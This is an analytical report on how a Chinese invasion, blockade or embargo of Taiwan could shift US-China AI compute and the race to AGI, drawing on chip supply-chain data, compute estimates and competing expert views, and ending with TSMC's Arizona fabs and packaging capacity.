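# How a Taiwan Invasion or Embargo Could Shift the US-China Balance in AI Compute and the Race to AGI

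## How AI chips are made and who holds them

Taiwan is a self-governing island off the coast of China, which claims it as its own territory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the processors that train and run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most of them in Taiwan. American firms design those processors and buy most of them. If China invaded Taiwan, blockaded it or took control of its exports, the world would lose much of its supply of new AI chips. Analysts disagree about whether that loss would leave the United States or China in the stronger position.

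Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Some governments treat AGI as a race because they expect the first country to build it to gain an economic and military advantage that rivals would struggle to reverse. They also suspect that AGI would speed up AI research, so a lead of months could grow to years. Compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, is one of the main things a country needs to compete, and it depends on a supply chain that runs through Taiwan.

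### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs Blackwell, a recent generation of AI accelerator (a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models), and TSMC manufactures it. Google also relies on TSMC to make its own accelerator, the TPU, but has long worked on the chip with another American firm, Broadcom, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. This division of labour is decades old. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes American companies investing in design while Taiwanese companies invest in manufacturing technique, above all in improving yield, the number of usable chips per wafer.

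TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers in a factory called a fab. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML supplies. The resulting piece of silicon, called the logic die, does the computing. A die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia puts two side by side in each Blackwell chip.

A logic die needs a fast supply of data to avoid sitting idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this with stacks of memory dies, which sit next to the logic die inside the same package, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. South Korean firms, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung, make most HBM.

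The parts are joined in a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. Logic and memory sit together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, because ordinary circuit boards cannot carry the thousands of connections between them. A Blackwell package holds the two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, is becoming more important as packages grow. Epoch AI reports in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that by 2028 TSMC plans to make packages 14 times the area a lithography machine can print at once, up from 5.5 times in 2026. TSMC also does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, and Taiwanese firms test the finished chips.

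Other manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers. Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, with Mexico ahead in the second quarter, according to figures from the bank Banamex reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. China's share of US computer equipment purchases fell from 60.4% in 2017 to 2% now. Much of what Mexico ships to the US has first come from Taiwan. S&P Global (2026) found that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146.4% in the year to June 2026, led by computer servers. Mexican assembly therefore offers little protection if Taiwan stops shipping.

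The servers finally go into a data centre, where installation can take weeks or months after delivery. The building needs roughly twice as much electricity as the chips alone.

Chip design is mostly American and memory mostly Korean, while leading-edge fabrication, packaging and much of server assembly are concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC also has a fab in Arizona, but its output is still small relative to American demand. No part of the chain has much spare capacity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judged in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

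### Does Taiwan make 90% of advanced chips?

The common claim that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's advanced chips deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The Stimson Center states it fairly carefully, saying that AI requires some of the most advanced logic chips available and that Taiwan makes about 90% of those, but it cites no source for the number. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, using data on production capacity as of 2024. Its figure for less advanced chips is 31%.

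Both can be roughly right, because "advanced" has no fixed boundary. A broad definition includes factories outside Taiwan, and Bloomberg's own report names South Korea's Samsung alongside TSMC as a main producer of chips at 5 nanometres and below (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer). Taiwan's share is higher under a narrow definition, and an older report by RAND, an American policy research organisation, described production of the highest-end semiconductors as "almost entirely in Taiwan". Capacity also differs from output, since a factory can stand partly idle.

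TSMC receives 70% of the global revenue of foundries, which are firms that make chips to other companies' designs. This figure is often cited in discussions of Taiwan's chipmaking, but it includes TSMC's plants outside Taiwan and its older products, so it doesn't measure how much leading-edge production takes place in Taiwan.

None of these figures directly measures Taiwan's share of AI accelerators, which is the share that matters here. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which Bloomberg lists among TSMC's customers, sell or help design the accelerators that make up most of the world's AI compute. American AI's dependence on Taiwan is therefore probably closer to 90% than to 62%. The 62% figure better fits the wider economy of phones, computers and cars, which Bloomberg set out to model.

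### Counting compute

Counting chips is a poor way to compare countries, because one new accelerator can do the work of many old ones. Analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it like this:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

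Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

The peak figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ a good deal. The newest accelerator from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the Ascend 950DT. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic, a still coarser number format, but has only twice the memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. The gap would therefore be smaller on work limited by memory bandwidth than the arithmetic figures suggest. Software widens the gap, because Nvidia's is far more mature and keeps more of the chip busy. Epoch AI thinks that, on balance, H100e currently overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

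The unit can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that do long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips.

The estimates are also uncertain because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals run from a low figure to one about twice as high, so a tenfold difference between two estimates means much more than a difference of ten or twenty per cent, which means very little.

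The stock of compute is what is already installed, and the flow is what is added each year. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that Nvidia alone would produce 23 million H100e this year, more than all companies combined had sold by the end of 2025, while Huawei would produce 880,000. Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone.

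The flow of new chips is that large because it is growing very fast. According to Epoch AI, the compute added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If growth continues at that rate, the most recent year's chips will always make up about 60% of all the compute sold up to that point. This figure is simple arithmetic and ignores chip retirements.

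A cutoff, meaning the loss of Taiwan's AI chip output to outside buyers, would leave existing servers running. Because AI chips last for several years, a country would keep the lead it had on the day shipments stopped. But it would lose its supply of new chips, and one year's supply is worth more than all the chips that came before it.

### Who has the compute now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page has the newest estimate of AI compute by location, from October 2026. Based on customs records and domestic production data, it estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Dividing the first share by the second gives a US lead of about 7 to 1 by location. An earlier count by location, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered 500 large systems and found that the United States had about 75%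 of their performance and China had 15%.

Ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71%. That is nearly 14 times the Chinese share, without counting any other American owners.

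One Chinese figure is twice the other, and the difference between counting chips by location and counting them by owner cannot explain much of that gap. A Chinese company may own chips in Malaysia, and a foreign company may run chips in Shanghai, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* documentation says that most Chinese-owned chips are likely in China.

Smuggling probably explains more. The ownership estimate leaves out chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central figure to the ownership estimate raises China's share from about 5% to about 8% and cuts the 14-to-1 ratio to about 8 to 1. Customs records may capture part of this trade, so the location estimate may well include some of the chips that the ownership estimate misses. China recorded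 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with smuggling.

The dates matter too, because the ownership figures stop at December 2025 and the location estimate came out ten months later, in a year when the industry was on course to more than double the world's stock.

Neither estimate covers the compute that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, which US rules generally permit. Compute can also be measured by who uses it, rather than where it is or who owns it, and use is often what matters most to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. In a crisis, though, rented compute is the easiest kind to lose. A Chinese developer that trains its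 models on servers in Malaysia can use them only as long as the owner and the owner's government allow it.

The figures for China are less reliable than those for the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little. But the United States has several times as much AI compute as China on all of these measures, so only a very large error would erase its lead.

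### Four ways to stop the chips, and one that already exists

China could interrupt Taiwan's chip exports in several ways. Some would stop production, while others would only change who gets the chips. Newspapers tend to use the terms for these actions loosely.

| Term | What happens | Finished chips | The factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Chinese coast guard or customs officers control traffic to and from Taiwan and present this as law enforcement | Some still leave, with delays; Beijing can choose which | Keep running while supplies arrive |
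| Blockade | China's military closes Taiwan's ports and airspace | Almost none leave | Run down as imported materials and fuel run out |
| Embargo | A government bans the trade; here, usually Beijing stops chips from Taiwan reaching the United States | Leave for permitted buyers only | Keep running |
| Invasion | Chinese forces attack and try to take the island | None leave during the fighting | May lose power, staff or the buildings themselves |

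A quarantine can be hard to distinguish from a blockade. Bloomberg Economics describes a scenario in which China begins a blockade with a bureaucratic formality, such as a new customs authority that inspects every shipment to and from Taiwan. The effect on chip exports would depend heavily on whether the inspections also covered air cargo, since chips are light enough to ship by air.

A blockade would disrupt both Taiwan's chip exports and the imports its fabs depend on. The fabs need helium for their cleanrooms, for example, and Qatar, which normally produces about a third of the world's supply, had to halt production this year because of the war in Iran. In Bloomberg's model, a blockade cuts the output of advanced electronics by 60%. In a war that draws in the United States, output outside China falls by 75%, as shipping disruption and the loss of Taiwanese packaging and materials add to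 the losses, and China's own manufacturers run 30% short of chips. These numbers follow fairly directly from the assumption that factories using chips cut output in line with chip supply. Stockpiles would reduce the losses at first. Bloomberg also expects an invasion to begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks, and doubts that engineers would keep coming to work under siege.

In an embargo, Taiwan's fabs would keep making and exporting chips, but not to American buyers. To impose one, Beijing would need influence over Taiwan's exports, whether through conquest, a negotiated settlement or a credible threat. China might gain chips in an embargo while the United States lost them, whereas a blockade or a war would leave both countries short.

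China has no embargo of this kind in place today, but the United States restricts chip exports to China. It imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It has since allowed exports of the stronger H200, but Chinese customs officials blocked the first imports, according to press reports cited by TIME. Beijing has also used export controls on raw materials for chipmaking, and Chinese exports to Taiwan of germanium, a semiconducting mineral, fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

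Like the American controls, a closure of Taiwan would limit China's access to Nvidia chips. TSMC makes both the chips that China buys legally and those that smugglers bring in. A blockade would cut off that supply along with America's, leaving China with its existing stock and whatever it could make at home.

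## Three views of what losing Taiwan would do to the race

Analysts disagree about how a cutoff of Taiwan's chips would affect the AI race. Some expect the United States to lose its lead, because almost all of its AI hardware comes from Taiwan. Others expect it to stay ahead, because China would also lose its foreign chips and makes few good ones of its own. Still others doubt that a cutoff would decide the race, whichever country had more chips afterward.

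Much of the writing on how losing Taiwan would affect the AI race is mainly about a related question, usually whether Beijing will attack or whether Washington should fight. It discusses the effect on AI in passing, sometimes in a sentence or two, so it takes some work to find the basis for each conclusion.

### The United States would lose its lead

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It divides what an AI developer needs into data, algorithms and computing power. China has plenty of data, from more than 1.1 billion internet users, and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but it lacks computing power. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted this in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model matched its leading competitors with far fewer chips, had to delay a later release because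 it did not have enough of them.

On this account, the American advantage lies in compute, and that compute comes from Taiwan. Without Taiwan, the two countries would compete mainly on data and talent, where China is no weaker. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI*, written in April 2026, starts from the similar premise that compute is the main physical input to AI and that the war was much less likely to disrupt the supply of labour or data.

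Powers-Riggs and Bresnick then argue that nobody else can fill the gap soon. They write that TSMC is the only company making chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2025, but those chips had to go to Taiwan for further work before American customers could use them. They think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

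That date matters because each new plant in Arizona reduces the harm that losing Taiwan would do to American AI, so an early attack would do the most damage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call this a shrinking window of opportunity, during which China could catch up or even take the lead.

They also think American policy has made an attack more tempting. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an attack. For decades it applied to China too, because an attack would have cut off China's own supply. Export controls have since barred Chinese buyers from TSMC's best chips, and stricter enforcement further reduces what Beijing would lose by shutting TSMC down.

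The political calendar adds to the worry. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has ordered his armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A Communist Party congress follows late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. According to Defense One (2025), Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are among those who expect AGI by 2029. If they are right, the deciding years of the race will come while American developers still depend on Taiwan.

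Powers-Riggs and Bresnick hedge this more than their title suggests. They say twice that Taiwan is above all a political issue for Beijing, and they give several reasons why Xi might hold back, including a weak economy, doubts about his army, and the possibility that Beijing regards AGI as hype. These are reasons to doubt that China would cause a cutoff, but they don't reduce the effect a cutoff would have on American AI.

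Sherry Hsiao gives a different account of Beijing's motives in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted Taiwan long before large language models mattered, and they would still want it if it had no economic value. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Beijing would have little reason to do this if it planned to seize Taiwan for its chip factories.

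Although Hsiao doubts that chips would motivate an invasion, this evidence supports the claim that a cutoff would hurt the United States more. If China is already building an AI industry that doesn't need TSMC, TSMC's closure would hurt it less. OpenAI went to TSMC for its first AI chip, Jalapeño, but American dependence goes well beyond one company. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers and partners in Taiwan, and AMD's competing Helios needs several Taiwanese packaging and server firms. A new fab in Arizona would replace only part of that network.

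President Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment will make much difference before the competition reaches a decisive stage, because AI models are improving quickly while new plants are short of labour and water.

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, makes a similar case to American readers, whom he has an obvious interest in persuading. In *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, Lin (2026) uses Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's description of the AI industry as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin argues that if any layer is missing, the whole thing collapses. A later article by Lin in *Foreign Affairs*, as summarised in Digi24's *Alianța care decide viitorul AI și echilibrul tehnologic global*, adds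 that the United States must gain or keep an advantage in every layer to beat China, and needs Taiwan to do so.

Lin's figure of roughly 90% of the world's AI servers refers to Taiwan in the June article but to Taiwanese companies in the *Foreign Affairs* article. The second version is more plausible, since firms such as Foxconn also assemble servers in Mexico. The US State Department replied warmly but focused on investment in Arizona. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that a spokesperson welcomed a further $100 billion that TSMC has promised to spend on American plants.

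Richards and Hanacek go further than Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. In *The Cost of Abandoning Taiwan* (2026), they imagine that the United States stands aside while Beijing forces Taiwan under its control. They predict the erosion and "likely collapse" of American leadership in advanced computing, including the race to AGI. They also predict that China would control the world's best chip factories and gain an unparalleled advantage in AI hardware. This depends on the factories surviving and on China being able to run them, whereas Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument requires only that the chips stop reaching the United States.

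In Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC*, an industry analyst argues that China would gain even if Taiwan's chip factories were destroyed. Taiwan has 22% of the world's chipmaking capacity, South Korea 28% and China 12%. The analyst says that if a war removed the first two, China's share would rise to about a third. Those figures give 24%, and they cover every kind of chip, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines. South Korea also makes most of the memory in AI chips, so a war that spread there would hurt American AI even if factories in Arizona could make all the processors it needed.

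For China to overtake, its own supply also has to keep growing while America's stalls. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur model that adds an invasion to the well-known forecasting scenario AI 2027, assumes this happens. Its Chinese developer keeps adding compute exponentially, with no allowance for chips smuggled or bought from Taiwan, and the paper doesn't justify that growth.

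### The United States would stay ahead

People who expect a lasting American lead think China still has a good deal to lose, because it still gets Nvidia chips, all made by TSMC, through legal sales and smuggling. In a war, Washington would almost certainly halt the legal sales and would have far more reason to pursue smugglers than in peacetime. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, by contrast, describe a China that has already lost most of its access to TSMC.

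Epoch AI's estimates give this premise some support. Combining its central estimate of smuggled chips with its count of the chips that Chinese companies openly own implies that smuggling had supplied about two-fifths of China's compute by the end of 2025. Epoch's range for smuggling is wide, so the share could be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths. Some of the remaining chips were also made by TSMC and bought legally from Nvidia. Epoch was estimating who holds the world's chips, not forecasting the effects of a war.

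Taking TSMC's factories probably would not make up China's loss, according to Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024). The think tank, which argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, considers it implausible that China could absorb Taiwan's chip industry and keep it running. It says the captured factories would be a "hollow prize" because they need inputs from the United States and its allies that China cannot replace.

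The best-known of those inputs is ASML's lithography machine. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that such a machine, rather than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, may deter the next war over Taiwan. The paper is about deterrence, not who would win an AI race, but if China depends on ASML enough to be deterred from a war, that dependence would also limit what it could make after one.

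A war might destroy Taiwan's chip factories before China could use them. *DeepSeek and Taiwan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether seizing the fabs might be China's fastest route to superintelligence, but drops the idea because "once war starts, the fabs are gone." Some analysts, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, want Washington or Taipei to make clear in advance that they would destroy the fabs in a conflict. Much of TSMC's skill also lies with its engineers, who could leave or refuse to cooperate. On these premises, everyone would lose Taiwan's production, including China.

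Each country would then have to rely on the chips it already had and any it could make or buy elsewhere. The United States would start with about seven times as much compute on its soil as China. It would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever chips Intel, the largest American chipmaker, could make. It might also be able to buy from Samsung if the war did not spread to South Korea.

China's own fabs would probably keep working too, since an enemy would find it hard to stop them without bombing the mainland. But they would add to a much smaller stock. The output Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 is about 6% of the compute the United States had at the end of 2025. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year, its total production from 2026 on would not match that American stock, which has grown a great deal since, until early 2030. This calculation leaves out China's smaller chip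 designers, but it suggests why people who hold this view are calm about a few years of Chinese growth.

A wider war might favour the country with the larger stock of chips even more. China could try to disable the Arizona plant, perhaps with a cyberattack, and the United States would probably respond by attacking Chinese fabs. If neither side could make chips any more, the balance would depend almost entirely on the chips each had already installed. The US government could also push the companies that own most of America's compute to pool it for a single developer, which would greatly increase that developer's compute without any new chips. The Chinese government could do the same, but China has far less compute to pool.

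The United States would probably also have more help from other countries than China would. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure chip supply chains among friendly countries. China Money Network reports that the declaration now has 25 signatories, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Signing it does not guarantee that they would supply chips in wartime. Still, companies in these places make much of what an AI chip needs besides TSMC's work, and American buyers would have a stronger claim to those supplies than Chinese buyers.

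People who predict how losing Taiwan would affect the race tend to do so tentatively. They are confident that China would lose its foreign chips, and Defense Priorities is confident that captured factories would be of little use. They are less sure of the overall effect because it depends on how fast chip production grows in America compared with China, and a war could change both rates.

They also worry that the United States could settle a crisis by giving up much of the advantage it would have kept in a war. If Taiwan's factories survived, Beijing could use them as leverage. It could blockade Taiwan or seize some of its outlying islands, then offer to back down in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's and ASML's technology. American leaders who did not expect AGI soon might see such a deal as a small concession to avoid a war, or even as a new market for American companies.

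In this view, American developers could lose most of their supply of new chips, delay their next models by years and still have more compute than anyone in China.

### Taiwan would not settle the race

Some people think both arguments give Taiwan too much weight, partly because a war would hold everyone back. Bloomberg Economics estimates that China would lose 11% of its GDP in the first year and the United States 6.6% (Insurance Journal, 2026). South Korea would lose 23%, Japan 14.7% and the European Union 10.9%. American developers would turn to these three economies for memory, chipmaking materials and lithography machines, so the countries best placed to help replace TSMC would be in serious trouble themselves.

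At a congressional hearing on AGI in September 2025, a witness named Hammond warned that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression" because Beijing would cut off the island's advanced chips, Defense One reported. A depression would presumably slow data centre construction too, since companies build data centres with borrowed money and in expectation of future customers. If a war set the US and China back by about the same amount, AGI would arrive later and the leading country would probably stay ahead. Its lead might shrink, though, because China could have a larger share of the world's chip industry after it was rebuilt than before.

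Another reason is that a war over Taiwan could start well before leaders on either side take AGI seriously, because China has reasons to fight besides the AI race. Forecasts about AI often assume the race would cause the war, usually because China sees itself falling behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that American reliance on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a major stake in peace but makes a war no less likely. Hsiao similarly says that Beijing wants unification whatever happens to AI.

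If the timing of a war has little to do with AI, Taiwan's importance to the race depends largely on when the war happens relative to AGI. A war after one country had built AGI would come too late to change who got there first. A war in the late 2020s, with AGI not due until the late 2030s, would leave perhaps a decade to build factories elsewhere. Taiwan would be decisive only if the cutoff came in the few years before AGI, when developers had no time to find other suppliers. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think those years may be close. Anyone who expects AGI later has less reason to think a war would fall within those years.

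A war might also prompt leaders who had paid little attention to AGI to treat it as a weapon and order attacks on each other's fabs and data centres. Such sabotage could set both countries back considerably, and it is very hard to predict which would recover first.

The last reason for doubt is that compute may be the wrong measure. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the growth from AI will go mainly to those who use it, wherever the chips come from, and that the "real race" is about deregulation and economic growth. The post is about American industrial policy, not war. But if it is right, a country could lose the contest for chips and still gain more from AI than its rival by adopting the technology faster.

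China may be betting on something like this. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that China seems to be concentrating on uses of AI such as robotics, and that Chinese researchers are also trying routes to advanced AI that don't rely on large language models. If one of those routes worked, counting accelerators made for language models would be a poor way to judge who was winning.

Better algorithms could also weaken the link between chips and results. The US has a large advantage in compute, but Hsiao reports a general belief that its lead in AI is a matter of months. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model good enough to alarm Washington and Wall Street. If a sevenfold advantage in compute gives the US a lead of only a few months, losing some of that advantage may not set it back very much.

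There are two good replies to this. *DeepSeek and Taiwan* accepts that clever algorithms make AI cheaper, but argues that a more powerful model still takes far more compute than a weaker one, so a country with better algorithms and more chips would beat one with better algorithms alone. Hsiao also mentions accusations that Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusations are true, some of China's progress depends on American progress, and the gap of a few months is weaker evidence of what Chinese developers could achieve if the American ones slowed down.

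Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan cannot justify American military intervention. Many people in this camp would welcome that conclusion, although Goldstein reaches it without discussing who would build AGI first. TSMC is spending about a quarter of a trillion dollars on ten American plants, which should in theory make the United States safer by reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers in a crisis. Goldstein fears the investment will instead make the country less safe, because it may come to look like a "large bribe" that gives Americans a bigger stake in Taiwan and draws them into a war with a nuclear-armed China that cares about the island far more than they do.

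Goldstein is applying a more general view of what America should fight for. Kavanagh (2026), in *A second island chain strategy for Asia*, published by Defense Priorities, names only two American interests in Asia that deserve military protection: the safety of the US homeland, and access to important markets and trade routes. Defense Priorities had already applied similar reasoning to chips in 2024, when it argued that neither the possible loss of Taiwan's factories nor their capture by China justified risking a great-power war.

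Richards and Hanacek strongly disagree with Goldstein. They accept that a war might bring catastrophic losses and even come close to nuclear use, but they think abandoning Taiwan would harm America more in the long run. Their judgement depends largely on what they expect Beijing to do with TSMC. Someone who thinks the captured factories would be useless, or that AGI is decades away, can accept the rest of their analysis and come much closer to Goldstein's view.

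### Where the disagreement lies

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "lead". Suppose that after a cutoff each country adds a steady amount of compute every year from sources outside Taiwan, and that no chips wear out. Then:

US lead after t years = (US stock + t × US yearly additions) ÷ (Chinese stock + t × Chinese yearly additions)

If neither country adds anything, the lead stays the same. If the United States starts with 7 units to China's 1, it has to add seven times as much as China each year to keep that ratio. If it instead adds 3 units a year and China adds 1, then after two years the United States has 13 units to China's 3, and its lead has fallen from 7 to about 4.3. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a lead can shrink while the leader is still producing more.

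Drawing level would be much harder for China, because it would have to add more compute each year than the United States until it had closed the whole gap. The two camps could both be right if one meant that the American lead would shrink and the other that it would survive. Their only real disagreement is about whether China could produce more than America's remaining suppliers, and whether it could do so before someone builds AGI.

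People also judge the outcome against different baselines. If both expected the US lead to keep growing, an American official would count a frozen lead as a serious loss, while a Chinese official would count it as a gain.

The rest of the dispute comes down to the following questions.

| Question | "The US would lose its lead" | "The US would stay ahead" | "Taiwan would not settle it" |
|---|---|---|---|
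| How soon could factories outside Taiwan supply American AI? | Not before about 2030 | Soon enough to keep ahead of China | Soon enough, if AGI is still far off |
| How much AI compute could China make without Taiwan? | Enough to catch up while American supply stalls | Too little for years | Matters less than how well China uses it |
| How much does China still depend on TSMC? | Little, and less as it builds its own industry | Heavily, through legal sales and smuggling | Enough for a war to slow both countries |
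| Could China capture TSMC's factories and run them? | Richards and Hanacek assume so; Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not need it | No | No, according to Defense Priorities |
| Could Beijing gain chips through pressure or a settlement? | Yes, if Washington stands aside | Yes, and this is the main danger to the lead | Yes, especially if leaders do not expect AGI soon |
| Does the AI race make a Chinese attack more likely? | Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it could; Hsiao doubts it | The argument works either way | Beijing's main reasons are political |
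| Does having more compute decide who reaches AGI first? | Largely | Largely | No, algorithms and adoption may matter more |

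## What could be produced outside Taiwan

If chip supplies from Taiwan stopped, the United States and its allies would still have one working TSMC fab in Arizona, Samsung's and Intel's factories, and the Korean memory makers. Accelerators require logic dies, memory and packaging, and at the end of 2026 packaging is the scarcest of the three, so it limits how many accelerators anyone can finish.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

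In 2020 TSMC announced a single $12 billion plant in Phoenix. It now plans to spend $265 billion on ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. TSMC broke ground on the latest phase on 4 December 2026, but only the first fab makes chips so far.

| Arizona fab | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
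|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | Working | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Building finished, machines going in | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and its successor, A16 | Under construction | By 2030, perhaps as early as 2028 |

TSMC has moved the planned opening of its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027, Focus Taiwan reported in January. For the third fab, Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* gives TSMC's official target as the end of the decade, while 周, in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, says it could contribute from 2028. The earlier date looks achievable. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, machines were due to enter the second fab in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. If the third fab also needs about a year from then to start production,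 it will open in the second half of 2028.

Arizona probably has well under a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, since it has one working fab and Taiwan has many. At the December ceremony, Tim Cook of Apple said he expected the site to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, and Lisa Su of AMD said her company had shipped millions of server processors made there. Trading Center warns against adding these numbers, because they cover different products, periods and stages of sale.

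The Apple number still gives a rough idea of how many AI chips the fab could make if it made nothing else. If the average Apple chip covers 100 square millimetres, about the size of a recent iPhone processor, a hundred million of them contain 10 billion square millimetres of working silicon. The two dies in a Blackwell take up about 1,600 square millimetres, so the same silicon would in theory make about 6 million Blackwells. Large dies waste more of the wafer's edge and are more likely to contain a defect, so 3 million is a safer guess. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, that comes to 7.5 million H100e a year.

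The industry will probably sell about 30 million H100e in 2026, if sales grow 2.5-fold from about 12 million in 2025. By this estimate, Arizona's first fab could make the logic dies for about a quarter of that, or an eighth if Apple's chips average half the assumed size. The fab's maximum output may be higher, because the estimate leaves out the wafers that already go to AMD and Nvidia.

A small part of TSMC's capacity can supply that much AI compute because much of the rest makes other products. Smartphones alone brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). After a cutoff, Washington would have to prioritize AI chips over chips for phones and ordinary servers, and Apple and AMD would lose their American supply.

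### Packaging

Those wafers would be of little use without somewhere to package the chips. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that even the chips on the first AI wafer Arizona made for Nvidia had to go to Taiwan to be packaged. AMD's server processors and Apple's phone chips can use simpler packaging because they don't sit beside stacks of HBM. Arizona's output is therefore a poor guide to how many finished AI accelerators America could make alone.

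TSMC has started to deal with this, but slowly. In January it was still applying for a permit to build its first packaging plant in Arizona. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in the state (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). In December TSMC's two packaging plants were still planned, and most AI wafers made in Arizona probably still crossed the Pacific to be packaged.

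There is little spare capacity elsewhere either. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed competition from EMIB-T, Intel's packaging method, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. But in October he said no other company could make packages as large as TSMC's in volume, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. Wei is not a neutral judge of his rivals, but customers' continued reliance on TSMC suggests he is largely right.

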